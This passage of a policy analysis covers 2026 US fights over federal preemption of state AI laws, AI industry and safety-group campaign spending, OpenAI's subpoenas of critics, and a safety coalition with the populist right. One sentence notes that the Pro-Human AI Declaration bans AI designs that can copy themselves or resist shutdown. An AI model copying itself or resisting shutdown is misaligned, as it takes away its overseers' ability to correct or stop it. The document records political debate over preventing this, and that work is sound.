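On November 19, after Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a third version. This version changes the preemption clause from a ceiling to a floor, so states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. The table compares how the three proposals would likely affect California's frontier law, Colorado's law on automated decisions, and a provision on layoffs in Connecticut's SB 5.

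| State law | June draft | July bill | November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Displaced for three years; federal duties and audits replace it | Still a target, at least where it covers transparency and incident reports | Survives where it is more protective |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | At risk, especially the vendor's duty to describe its training data | Survives | Survives |
| Connecticut SB 5, layoff notices | Survives; the draft adds a similar federal duty | Survives | Survives |

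Colorado's law shows why the June draft worried people outside the safety camp. A landlord's duties under that law, such as explaining a rejection, concern how the software is used and would probably have survived. Bullock does not make this distinction when he says the draft would almost certainly preempt the law. The law also requires the company that sells the software to describe its training data. Trahan's office had already said the draft would displace a California law about training data, so it would be hard to argue that Colorado's requirement would survive. A rejected tenant might have kept her right to an explanation, but her landlord would no longer have had much information about the software.

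Governor Ned Lamont, who had resisted Connecticut's earlier AI bills, signed SB 5 in 2026 even though CCIA asked him to veto it. The law requires employers who give notice of a mass layoff to tell the state whether the layoff is related to their use of AI. This rule governs employers' conduct after deployment, so none of the three proposals would affect it. But SB 5 is broad, and any provision that governed how companies build models would have faced the same problem under the June draft as Colorado's vendor rule.

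For SB 53, the choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor matters most for future state rules. California has required no outside audits, so July's version would give its residents a stricter rule than the one they lost. But the state could not add stronger transparency or incident-reporting duties later, and Bullock points out that lawmakers meant the first frontier laws as a foundation. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years. The summary of the July bill gives no expiry date for Section 9, so its preemption, though narrower, could have lasted longer.

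A floor avoids this problem. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an ordinary safety incident, as the June draft did, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force, and California could shorten its own.

It is harder to say which law is more protective when each is stricter in a different way. A company with $600 million in revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending could need a safety framework under California law but only the basic reports under federal law. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be in the opposite position. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties. Comparing individual duties would protect the public better, but companies would have to follow the strictest parts of several laws.

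The floor version also removes most of what industry was supposed to get from the bargain. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork they have now, and for frontier laws it mostly would. But the dozen or so companies with full duties can afford to track three deadlines. The patchwork is a more serious problem for the many ordinary businesses that use AI to hire, lend or rent, and both the July and November versions leave the state laws on those uses in place. So Congress can learn very little about the value of either version from CCIA's $600 billion estimate, whatever its merits.

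*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1 and that Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A Democratic House might well pass such a bill. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the signature of a president who wanted a minimally burdensome standard.

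### Why the safety groups refused

The June draft's flaws were enough to explain the refusal. Bullock had strong reasons to want it to succeed, but he judged that it would do more harm than good as written. Besides the broad preemption, he objected that it protected whistleblowers only if they reported violations of federal law, although a company could create a serious danger without breaking any. The draft also didn't clearly require a company to fix precautions that an auditor found inadequate. He thought most of the safety community would support it or stay neutral if its drafters could show that it displaced only the state frontier laws.

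But ARI's campaign is hard to explain as a reaction to these flaws. It had been collecting petitions for a month, and its advertisements started running a few days before the sponsors released the draft. The negotiations were no secret, so ARI may have known roughly what the draft would contain. Still, it was campaigning against preemption in general, and better whistleblower protections would probably not have changed its position.

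Leicht attributes the refusal to two tactical decisions. The safety groups thought their bargaining position would improve with time, so they expected a better offer if they blocked this one. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium, and its other members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules about catastrophic AI risks.

So far, events have favored waiting. The offer narrowed in July and became a floor in November. The safety groups cannot take all the credit, because the sponsors also faced House committees, other critics and then an election. But the groups' tactics seem to have held up better than Leicht's original forecast. In 2025 he saw no obvious way for voters and politicians to start caring more about frontier safety, and doubted that warning shots would be enough. Mythos then helped bring Trahan to the negotiations, and that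 summer's incidents put loss of control on the White House's agenda. By the time Leicht criticized the campaign against Trahan, he expected safety to become a mainstream concern.

Waiting is also risky. Congress had passed no frontier-safety law by the start of December 2026, and officials would still have to improvise if another dangerous model appeared. Bullock worried that critics who dismissed the draft outright did not appreciate the urgency.

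Some evidence suggests that the safety groups acted out of solidarity. ARI and Encode campaigned alongside Public Citizen and Demand Progress and turned down federal safety rules that Leicht called "unmistakably" real gains. Steinhauser defended state laws on child safety and consumer protection that his own group did not need. But the draft would also have displaced the safety camp's state laws and blocked stronger ones for three years, so the groups were protecting their own interests as well as their allies'. In public, they also argued for protecting children and consumers, who are popular with voters of both parties, at least as much as people harmed by biased software.

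Tactics therefore best explain the campaign, though the draft's flaws made the decision easier. The alliance mattered to the safety groups mainly because they had much to lose by breaking it. That is a weaker reason to stay allied than shared priorities, but it can still lead them to protect an ally for as long as they need one.

Leicht's bargain would have tested the alliance in a way that none of the three proposals did. The June draft threatened both camps' state laws, the July bill targeted the safety camp's, and the November version would leave either camp's stronger laws in place. A harder offer would give safety groups mandatory testing and emergency powers if they accepted the loss of state laws on hiring, housing and credit. They would then have to decide whether to give up their main goal to protect laws they had done little to pass.

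## Industry money, legal pressure and the 2026 primaries

The next Congress would decide whether state AI laws survived, so supporters and opponents of preemption both spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Technology investors set up a large campaign fund in August 2025, and safety advocates responded with their own. The investors' fund gave the ethics and safety camps a common opponent, but the safety advocates' fund drew on people from AI companies and effective altruism, whom many progressives already distrusted.

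### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors, although OpenAI claimed to be staying out of the midterms.

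The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other politicians learned that they might face similar spending if they opposed the industry. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes Leading the Future's choice of target in 2026 as an attempt to repeat this.

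Meta has its own committees. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) lists four, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Neither name mentions the company directly, but the first four initials of the second spell "META".

On the other side, ARI president Brad Carson co-founded the nonprofit Public First Action, which works with three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Its priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

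Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Many journalists assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden this use. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

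The restriction probably mattered less than it seems to. A nonprofit of this kind may campaign for candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, which usually means keeping it under half of its spending. By that measure, if the group spent $40 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it could spend almost as much from other donors on elections. Public education can also look a lot like campaigning. In one advertisement, the group told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

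Some of the other donors are known. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also contributed. But by the spring the super PACs had received at least $5.5 million through the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors and refused to. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found this hard to reconcile with the group's top policy issue, "Accountability and Transparency". Leading the Future named everyone who gave to its super PACs, although it also funds a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

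The safety advocates spent more than their opponents. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. An independent tracker cited by Stan found $79 million of AI super PAC money in House and Senate races. The two groups' combined spending is higher than that, probably because it includes state races and advertisements that do not count as election spending.

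### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks fought directly over the Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act to regulate frontier AI developers, was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then. He wanted independent testing of frontier models and a tax on AI to fund direct payments to displaced workers.

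The advertisements against Bores mainly attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that many on the left hate for its work on deportations, and for taking donations from its employees. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future's network. Bores had left the company in 2019, and Wimbish reported in the American Prospect that he quit because of its immigration work. An industry fund was therefore using a concern about surveillance and deportation, which the ethics camp shares, to defeat a candidate who had written a frontier-safety law.

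His supporters made the attacks themselves an issue. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC financed by unions and progressive groups, told voters in one advertisement that AI "oligarchs" were trying to buy the seat, then said, "Let's send them a message."

The table uses Transformer's figures for the larger spenders and Wimbish's for Guardrails Alliance.

| Spender | Side | Amount | Source of the money |
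|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million | Technology investors and executives |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million | Public First network |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive who has invested in Anthropic |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety |
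| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $250,000 in its first purchase of advertisements | Unions, progressive groups and tech workers |
| A super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million | The former New York mayor |

Other counts mostly agree. Sledge found $21.3 million from the two main networks in federal records. Subtracting its rival's share leaves about $13 million for Public First. NDTV Profit gives a higher figure for Public First, $15 million. All outside groups together spent more than $39 million, according to Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat*.

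On June 23, Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He had also sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher told the two AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the fund seems to deserve little credit. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, who endorsed him, and he was the favorite from the start. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. After Bores lost, the fund put out a general statement about its priorities and did not celebrate his defeat.

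Prediction markets give Calvin's argument some support. On Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% on the day before the vote. But Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained mostly from the other candidates. Bores's supporters had also spent about $19 million by then, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of their advertising.

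The fund may have cared less about the Manhattan race than about legislators elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, the signal was mixed, because a legislator who sponsors an AI law might face $8 million in attacks but might also get more than twice as much in support.

### Did money work elsewhere?

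Public First did better in North Carolina's 4th district, but lost goodwill on the left by winning there. In the week before the March primary, its Democratic super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner. Foushee won narrowly. Andrabi, whose organization Justice Democrats had backed Allam, complained that the advertisements presented Foushee as an opponent of Trump and of immigration raids and never mentioned AI. They also left out that Allam wanted a federal ban on new data centers and Foushee did not.

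He also objected that Foushee sat on the House Democrats' AI commission and was now taking help from the industry it was supposed to regulate. The worry is fair, but the commission did not prove easy for the industry to persuade. Its leaders, including Foushee, rejected the June draft that would have displaced state AI laws.

The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, promised to keep working on AI policy, and won. The race was much smaller than a Manhattan primary, but his win suggests that a Republican could defy both the administration and the industry without ending his career.

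Leading the Future's worst defeat came in November, when Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost after two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 won, but many ran in safe seats. Public First won ten of its 17 races.

Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

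Some of the fund's donors also pulled back. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, as OpenAI employees protested. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Still, the money could influence legislation without changing who wins elections. With 60 votes needed in the Senate, an opponent of regulation only needs access to enough members to stop or weaken a bill.

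### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had meanwhile put legal pressure on its critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025) reported that Encode received a subpoena in early August and that Calvin received another addressed to him personally.

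The Midas Project's turn came on August 19. The watchdog had compiled a long report on OpenAI's shift away from being a nonprofit. Tyler Johnston founded the group and was its only employee, according to Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

OpenAI asked for far more than financial records. In an account that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says the company wanted all his private communications about SB 53, California's frontier-safety law. Futurism reported that Johnston told an interviewer OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. The company also sought documents related to Musk and Meta, Gizmodo reported.

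Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas ordinary evidence-gathering. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, and said it had only submitted comments about making the bill consistent with other standards.

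Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about money. Musk's foundation had once been the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor, so OpenAI had some reason to wonder whether he was funding other critics. But it could have asked about funding without asking for every message about a state bill. Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with Encode. Johnston said his group had never taken Musk's money and would gladly have told OpenAI so if asked.

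A subpoena can hurt a small organization even if it has nothing to hide. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project, citing news coverage of the dispute. Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable was another way to limit what it could say.

There is little sign that the subpoenas brought the two camps together. Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity outside the safety camp, both accused OpenAI of intimidation, but each was defending itself, which is weaker evidence of solidarity than defending someone else would be. Calvin had also kept quiet for two months to avoid distracting from SB 53, so for most of that time potential allies may not have known what to object to.

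### The argument about "clean hands"

Guardrails Alliance came closer to uniting the two camps' causes. Its funders include the American Federation of Teachers, the Working Families Party and UltraViolet Action, a women's rights group. None of them belongs to the safety camp, but they spent money to defend the sponsor of a law about catastrophic risk, as Anthropic employees and effective altruists did through a separate fund.

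Adam Green, a founding board member of the super PAC's sister nonprofit, told Wimbish why they kept it separate. Anthropic had more money, he said, but lacked "clean hands", because an AI company could hardly warn voters that AI companies threatened their jobs and children. He wanted the progressive fund to expose who was paying for the industry's advertisements, so that the spending would turn voters against the industry.

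Andrabi went further, arguing that the left should treat every AI super PAC as an enemy. He saw the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI as a fight among billionaires whose companies all wanted data centers and government contracts. He cited the Trump administration's use of Anthropic's Claude in its attack on Iran and listed racially biased algorithms among the industry's harms.

Andrabi oversimplified when he described the Democratic super PAC as Anthropic's own. He was writing in March, before the restriction on the company's donation became public, and most of the money Public First Action had raised by June came from other donors. But the group was concealing most of their names, so skeptics could not check who they were. Undisclosed campaign money from a related network was hardly reassuring to critics who had complained in 2023 about effective altruists paying for congressional staff.

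Sacks had made a similar complaint from the right when he alleged regulatory capture. Progressives and accelerationists wanted opposite policies, but both thought a company that funds campaigns for its own regulation must expect to benefit.

The main reply is that nobody else could match the industry's money. Guardrails Alliance admitted that it could not, and its first ad purchase for Bores was about 3% of what Leading the Future spent against him. Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, said he donated to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could. A candidate facing $8 million in attacks may reasonably care more about getting help than about its source.

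That reply works for Bores, but not for Foushee. Rogelberg described the New York primary as the only race up to then in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other. In North Carolina, Public First was helping to defeat a progressive who wanted tighter limits on data centers than Foushee did, rather than matching money from Leading the Future.

Public First also helped one of the ethics camp's most useful allies. In November it backed Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, in his successful campaign for the US House. This was real support, but it came late, as safety groups had done little for the law while it was in trouble. Rutinel had also made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign, and protecting such laws from Congress was one of the fund's main aims. The fund could have supported him for that reason alone, without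 caring much about discrimination.

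## Safety advocates and the populist right

Safety advocates spent heavily on advertisements but gained little standing with Republican voters. Steve Bannon had that standing, and he helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Over the next year, several safety groups tried to build a lasting alliance with the populist right, the nationalist and religious conservatives in Trump's coalition who distrust large technology companies. People who work on surveillance and civil rights were uncomfortable with these allies.

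### What each side brought

The safety groups had staff and money. The Future of Life Institute employed more than 35 people full-time, according to its release *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its staff included a moral theologian who worked with religious communities and an organizer who worked with unions. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, by early 2024. Both groups could also count on famous scientists such as Yoshua Bengio to sign their statements.

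The conservatives had an audience through Bannon's show and through evangelical leaders such as Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, who could speak to churches. Amy Kremer knew how to draw a crowd. She was an early Tea Party organizer and had helped set up the Trump rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

Figures on the populist right also had their own objections to AI. Joe Allen, who covered the subject for Bannon's show, mainly opposes transhumanism, the hope that technology will free people from the limits of being human. He thinks Christians should worry about it because it puts human invention above God's creation, but he was never convinced that AI would wipe everyone out. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying to "supplant the human person and our families". Kremer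 objects to the billionaires who "deplatformed President Trump". She used the memory of social media censorship against AI companies, as accelerationists had used it against safety advocates.

The two sides could therefore make the same demand for different reasons. Someone who thinks a superhuman machine would escape control and someone who thinks it would offend God can both support a ban. They would disagree about the ban if a developer proved that its machine was safe.

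### The superintelligence statement and the New Orleans meeting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In a poll accompanying the statement, 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted developers to wait until they could confirm it was safe and controllable.

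Signing one sentence takes little effort, so the statement is weak evidence of whether its signers could work together. The institute's next project required more from participants. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark tried the idea out at a meeting in Manhattan, then invited about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The organizers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, had seen corporate interests take over other conferences.

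Nguyen dates the meeting to early January 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's page for participants, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives January 26–28. The institute organized the meeting, so its dates are almost certainly right.

The same page lists the participants. Ranya Ahmed, who oversees the American Civil Liberties Union's technical work on algorithmic justice, and Calli Schroeder, who runs EPIC's program on AI and human rights, came from the ethics camp. Two participants were from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and three were from the Center for AI Safety. Allen also attended, as did Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, the consumer group that had organized the big coalition against the moratorium. McGlynn's biography on the page calls the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides".

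Allen told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those present.

### What the declaration says and leaves out

The institute released the resulting document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on March 4. Its 33 principles include something for almost everyone who was at the hotel. Safety advocates got the ban on superintelligence, a requirement that powerful systems have an off-switch, and a rule against designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Religious conservatives got a principle against AI replacing family and faith communities, and another against legal personhood for AI. Progressives and unions got opposition to monopolies and government bailouts, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

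Much of the declaration would also appeal to AI ethics advocates. It would let people see, correct and delete their personal data, make both developers and deployers liable for defective systems, and require that it be possible to find out why a system caused harm.

But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination. The subject appears only in a supplementary statement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the union federation's technology arm, which warns of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asks for protection of workers' civil rights. The institute also denies that AI adoption is inevitable and stresses the technology's limits, which is close to what DAIR argued in 2023.

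People in New Orleans did discuss the matter. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account of the sessions for the G20 Interfaith Forum, mentions communities affected by algorithmic decisions about jobs and loans. Perhaps the drafters left out this issue, the ethics camp's central concern, because they wanted a text that Bannon could sign, and many Republicans associate rules on biased algorithms with "woke AI".

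It is fairly clear that the institute wrote the preamble, which matches the institute's draft word for word. Others had some say over the rest, including Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who missed the meeting but helped with the drafting. This makes the declaration better evidence of joint work than the October statement, though Weingarten's union belongs to neither camp.

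By November 2026, more than 900 people and 313 organizations had signed. The April list, which accompanies Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes several organizations in or close to the ethics camp, among them the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Justice Law, Common Cause and Public Citizen. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who now runs the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual. DAIR, AI Now, EPIC and the ACLU were not among the organizations listed.

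Reading much into those absences would be a mistake. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety did not sign either, although several of the center's staff signed in their own names. No ethics scholar seems to have publicly refused to sign. EPIC and the ACLU may have objected to the text or to the other signatories, or they may not sign documents of this kind.

The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 on two visions of AI policy. Among them, 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred the vision closer to the declaration. But the choice was lopsided, because one option promised human control, privacy, protected children and accountable companies, while the other offered speed and few rules. The poll shows that Trump voters are comfortable with the declaration's language, but it did not measure what they would give up to see it become law.

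### Humans First

The most ambitious attempt to organize conservatives was the group Humans First. According to Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, Allen began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization that became Humans First, and the center lent it money to get started.

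The founders wanted a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer who had worked on climate change, led the left wing. The center asked around for someone to lead the right, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, himself a former Tea Party organizer, recommended Kremer.

In March the group held town halls around the country. At one in a Manhattan church, between 50 and 75 people came to talk about jobs, electricity prices and chatbots. The organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, and from their major investors. Spitfire News reported that several people wore merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, while Allen, a Trump voter, sat in the back corner.

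The experiment ended a month later, when Humans First announced that it was now a movement of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair, and began to spin off its left wing as a separate organization. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Her explanation is believable, since a Trump loyalist and a Harris organizer would have trouble keeping each other's followers happy. Allen, who had wanted an organization for people tired of both parties, left over the split. McCoy had also left by August.

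Even before the split, the group did little to bring the ethics and safety camps together. McCoy came from climate and Democratic politics rather than from research on biased algorithms. The project gave the safety camp a conservative group that sometimes argued its case. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Such a requirement would be far stricter than anything in California's SB 53.

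The group then moved to an issue with a much larger following. On July 18 it called a national day of protest against data centers, and in September it sent a bus on a 27-state tour. It demanded local control, protection for people who pay electricity bills, and an end to "eminent domain and corporate welfare for Big Tech", according to Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026). Stopping a data center may slow AI down a little, but people who object to the noise will be satisfied if the company builds it in another county.

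### Governor DeSantis and child safety

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was a more powerful ally than Kremer, and he had already criticized Trump's order against state AI laws. He proposed a state AI Bill of Rights that would require a parent's consent for children to have accounts with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The state Senate passed it, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to hold a vote. In March, Kremer led a group from Humans First to Perez's office to demand one.

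On March 9, five days after the declaration, the Future of Life Institute announced that DeSantis had told state agencies to work with the institute. Its summary mentions two products: a training curriculum for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions. These are modest, but neither needed the House's approval. The form could also be useful to both camps. Arnold and Toner had wanted a public body to track AI incidents, and Florida would at least be collecting reports of one kind.

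Child safety became the main common ground because nobody blames the victims and some of their parents are effective campaigners. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, was in New Orleans and signed the declaration. A conservative can see such a case as an attack on the family, an ethics researcher can see a company that profits from manipulating lonely people, and a safety researcher can see a developer that doesn't control what its model says. All three would probably support testing chatbots on conversations about suicide before release, as the declaration demands.

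Child safety is easy to separate from other AI issues. Senator Ted Cruz tried to exempt it from the moratorium in 2025, and Trump's plan for a preemption law also exempts it. If Congress drafts such an exemption properly, many conservatives will have what they wanted, and state laws on discrimination and frontier models will lose some of their defenders.

### Why work with the right?

The advocates' argument starts with Republican control of the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026. Republicans had 53 senators, so opponents of the moratorium, which was in a budget bill, needed at least four of them even if every Democrat voted against it.

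Weingarten made a similar point to Nguyen, saying that her union could perhaps have pushed child safety alone, but that lawmakers would take more notice if it came with other unions, religious organizations and some allies from the other party. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing".

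The argument is strongest for budget bills. On most other bills, the Senate's 60-vote rule let Democrats block preemption without Republican votes. But the safety camp also wants to pass laws. A federal law would need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, and a state law in Florida or Texas would need the approval of a Republican legislature.

Some participants also argued that the danger from AI was serious enough to set other disagreements aside. Javorsky kept hearing in New Orleans that people would not "have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. McCoy similarly spoke of postponing other fights until they were safe from "the tyranny of Skynet".

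This argument will persuade people who already think AI might take over. To everyone else, it sounds like the ranking of risks that divided the camps in 2023. A transgender teenager or an undocumented immigrant may have good reason to think the other issues cannot wait.

### Maréchal's objection

Nathalie Maréchal, a researcher and advocate at Northeastern University, made the fullest case against business as usual. In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, Maréchal (2026) argues that nobody can judge a technology policy without asking which government will carry it out. In her view, Trump and much of the technology industry are attacking democracy together, and experts who assess proposals as if this were not happening are guilty of "appeasement at best". She does not mention Humans First or the declaration, but her argument applies to both.

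Maréchal's main example is age checks. A law that treats children differently requires a company to find out who is a child. The company can ask for official identification or estimate age from a picture of the user's face. Face estimates are inaccurate for many people and require users to hand over data they can never change. One safer method is for a checking service to tell the website only whether someone is over 18 and then delete the rest. But Maréchal expects companies to choose the cheapest method unless the law requires a safer one.

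The data could then end up with the government. The United States has no general privacy law to stop companies from selling the data to brokers, and federal agencies already buy from brokers what they would otherwise need a subpoena to get. Maréchal believes the Trump administration would use such records to persecute its opponents and other groups it dislikes. She objects to passing age-check laws now, though she accepts that parents are right to be outraged and says she could have a productive debate about age checks under a government that protected people's rights.

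Spitfire News found the same problem in that Manhattan church. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them, yet the group hosting the event supported the Florida bill, which would probably require age checks. When the reporter asked Allen about the backlash to such laws, he dismissed it as "bullshit".

Another concern is the effect on speech. A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot how to tell his parents that he is gay. If a state attorney general can sue over content that is "harmful to minors" and considers such a conversation harmful, the company's safest course is to make the chatbot change the subject. This concern has some basis, since Spitfire News recalls that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the federal Kids Online Safety Act, had strongly implied that its purpose was to limit what children could read online about being transgender.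 At the town hall, a Humans First organizer had praised Blackburn's plan for AI legislation.

Maréchal also accuses effective altruists of flooding technology policy with cash. Following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, she places them in the same family of ideologies as the accelerationists. On this view, the safety camp is a bad ally whether or not it invites Bannon.

### How far the objection reaches

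Much of the declaration is unaffected by the dispute over age checks. Installing an off-switch, testing a chatbot for its effect on suicidal people, and holding a developer liable for a defect do not require knowing a user's age. Many protections for children can also cover everyone. For example, a rule that no chatbot may claim to be human can apply without identification checks. The declaration's principles on free speech and personal data give its signers grounds to object to a badly written child-safety bill, though doing so may annoy their allies.

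The Florida bill is harder to defend against this criticism, because requiring parental consent for a child's account makes little sense unless the company knows which users are children. Supporters could have included the safeguards Maréchal describes, such as prompt deletion, and a civil-liberties group might have insisted on them if one had been involved.

If her argument holds for child safety, it also holds for much of what the ethics camp wants. A federal law against biased algorithms would depend on the same Justice Department that joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Accelerationists similarly warn that whoever builds a system to control AI cannot choose who will run it. Advocates would probably do better to prefer laws that leave officials little discretion, or that private citizens can enforce in court. This isn't a reason to wait for a better president, because companies will keep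 releasing chatbots in the meantime.

### The charge from the right

Conservative critics had the opposite worry, that the left was using them. During the Manhattan town hall, David Sacks shared an essay about Humans First and called the group "a censorship power play". The post had more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

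In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists could not directly persuade conservatives to support AI regulation because their donors were progressives from the San Francisco area. He said they therefore built a fake grassroots movement and recruited Allen to front it. Schachtel accepted that Bannon and Beck sincerely distrusted AI, but thought the organizers had "harvested" their views for a plan to control what AI systems may say.

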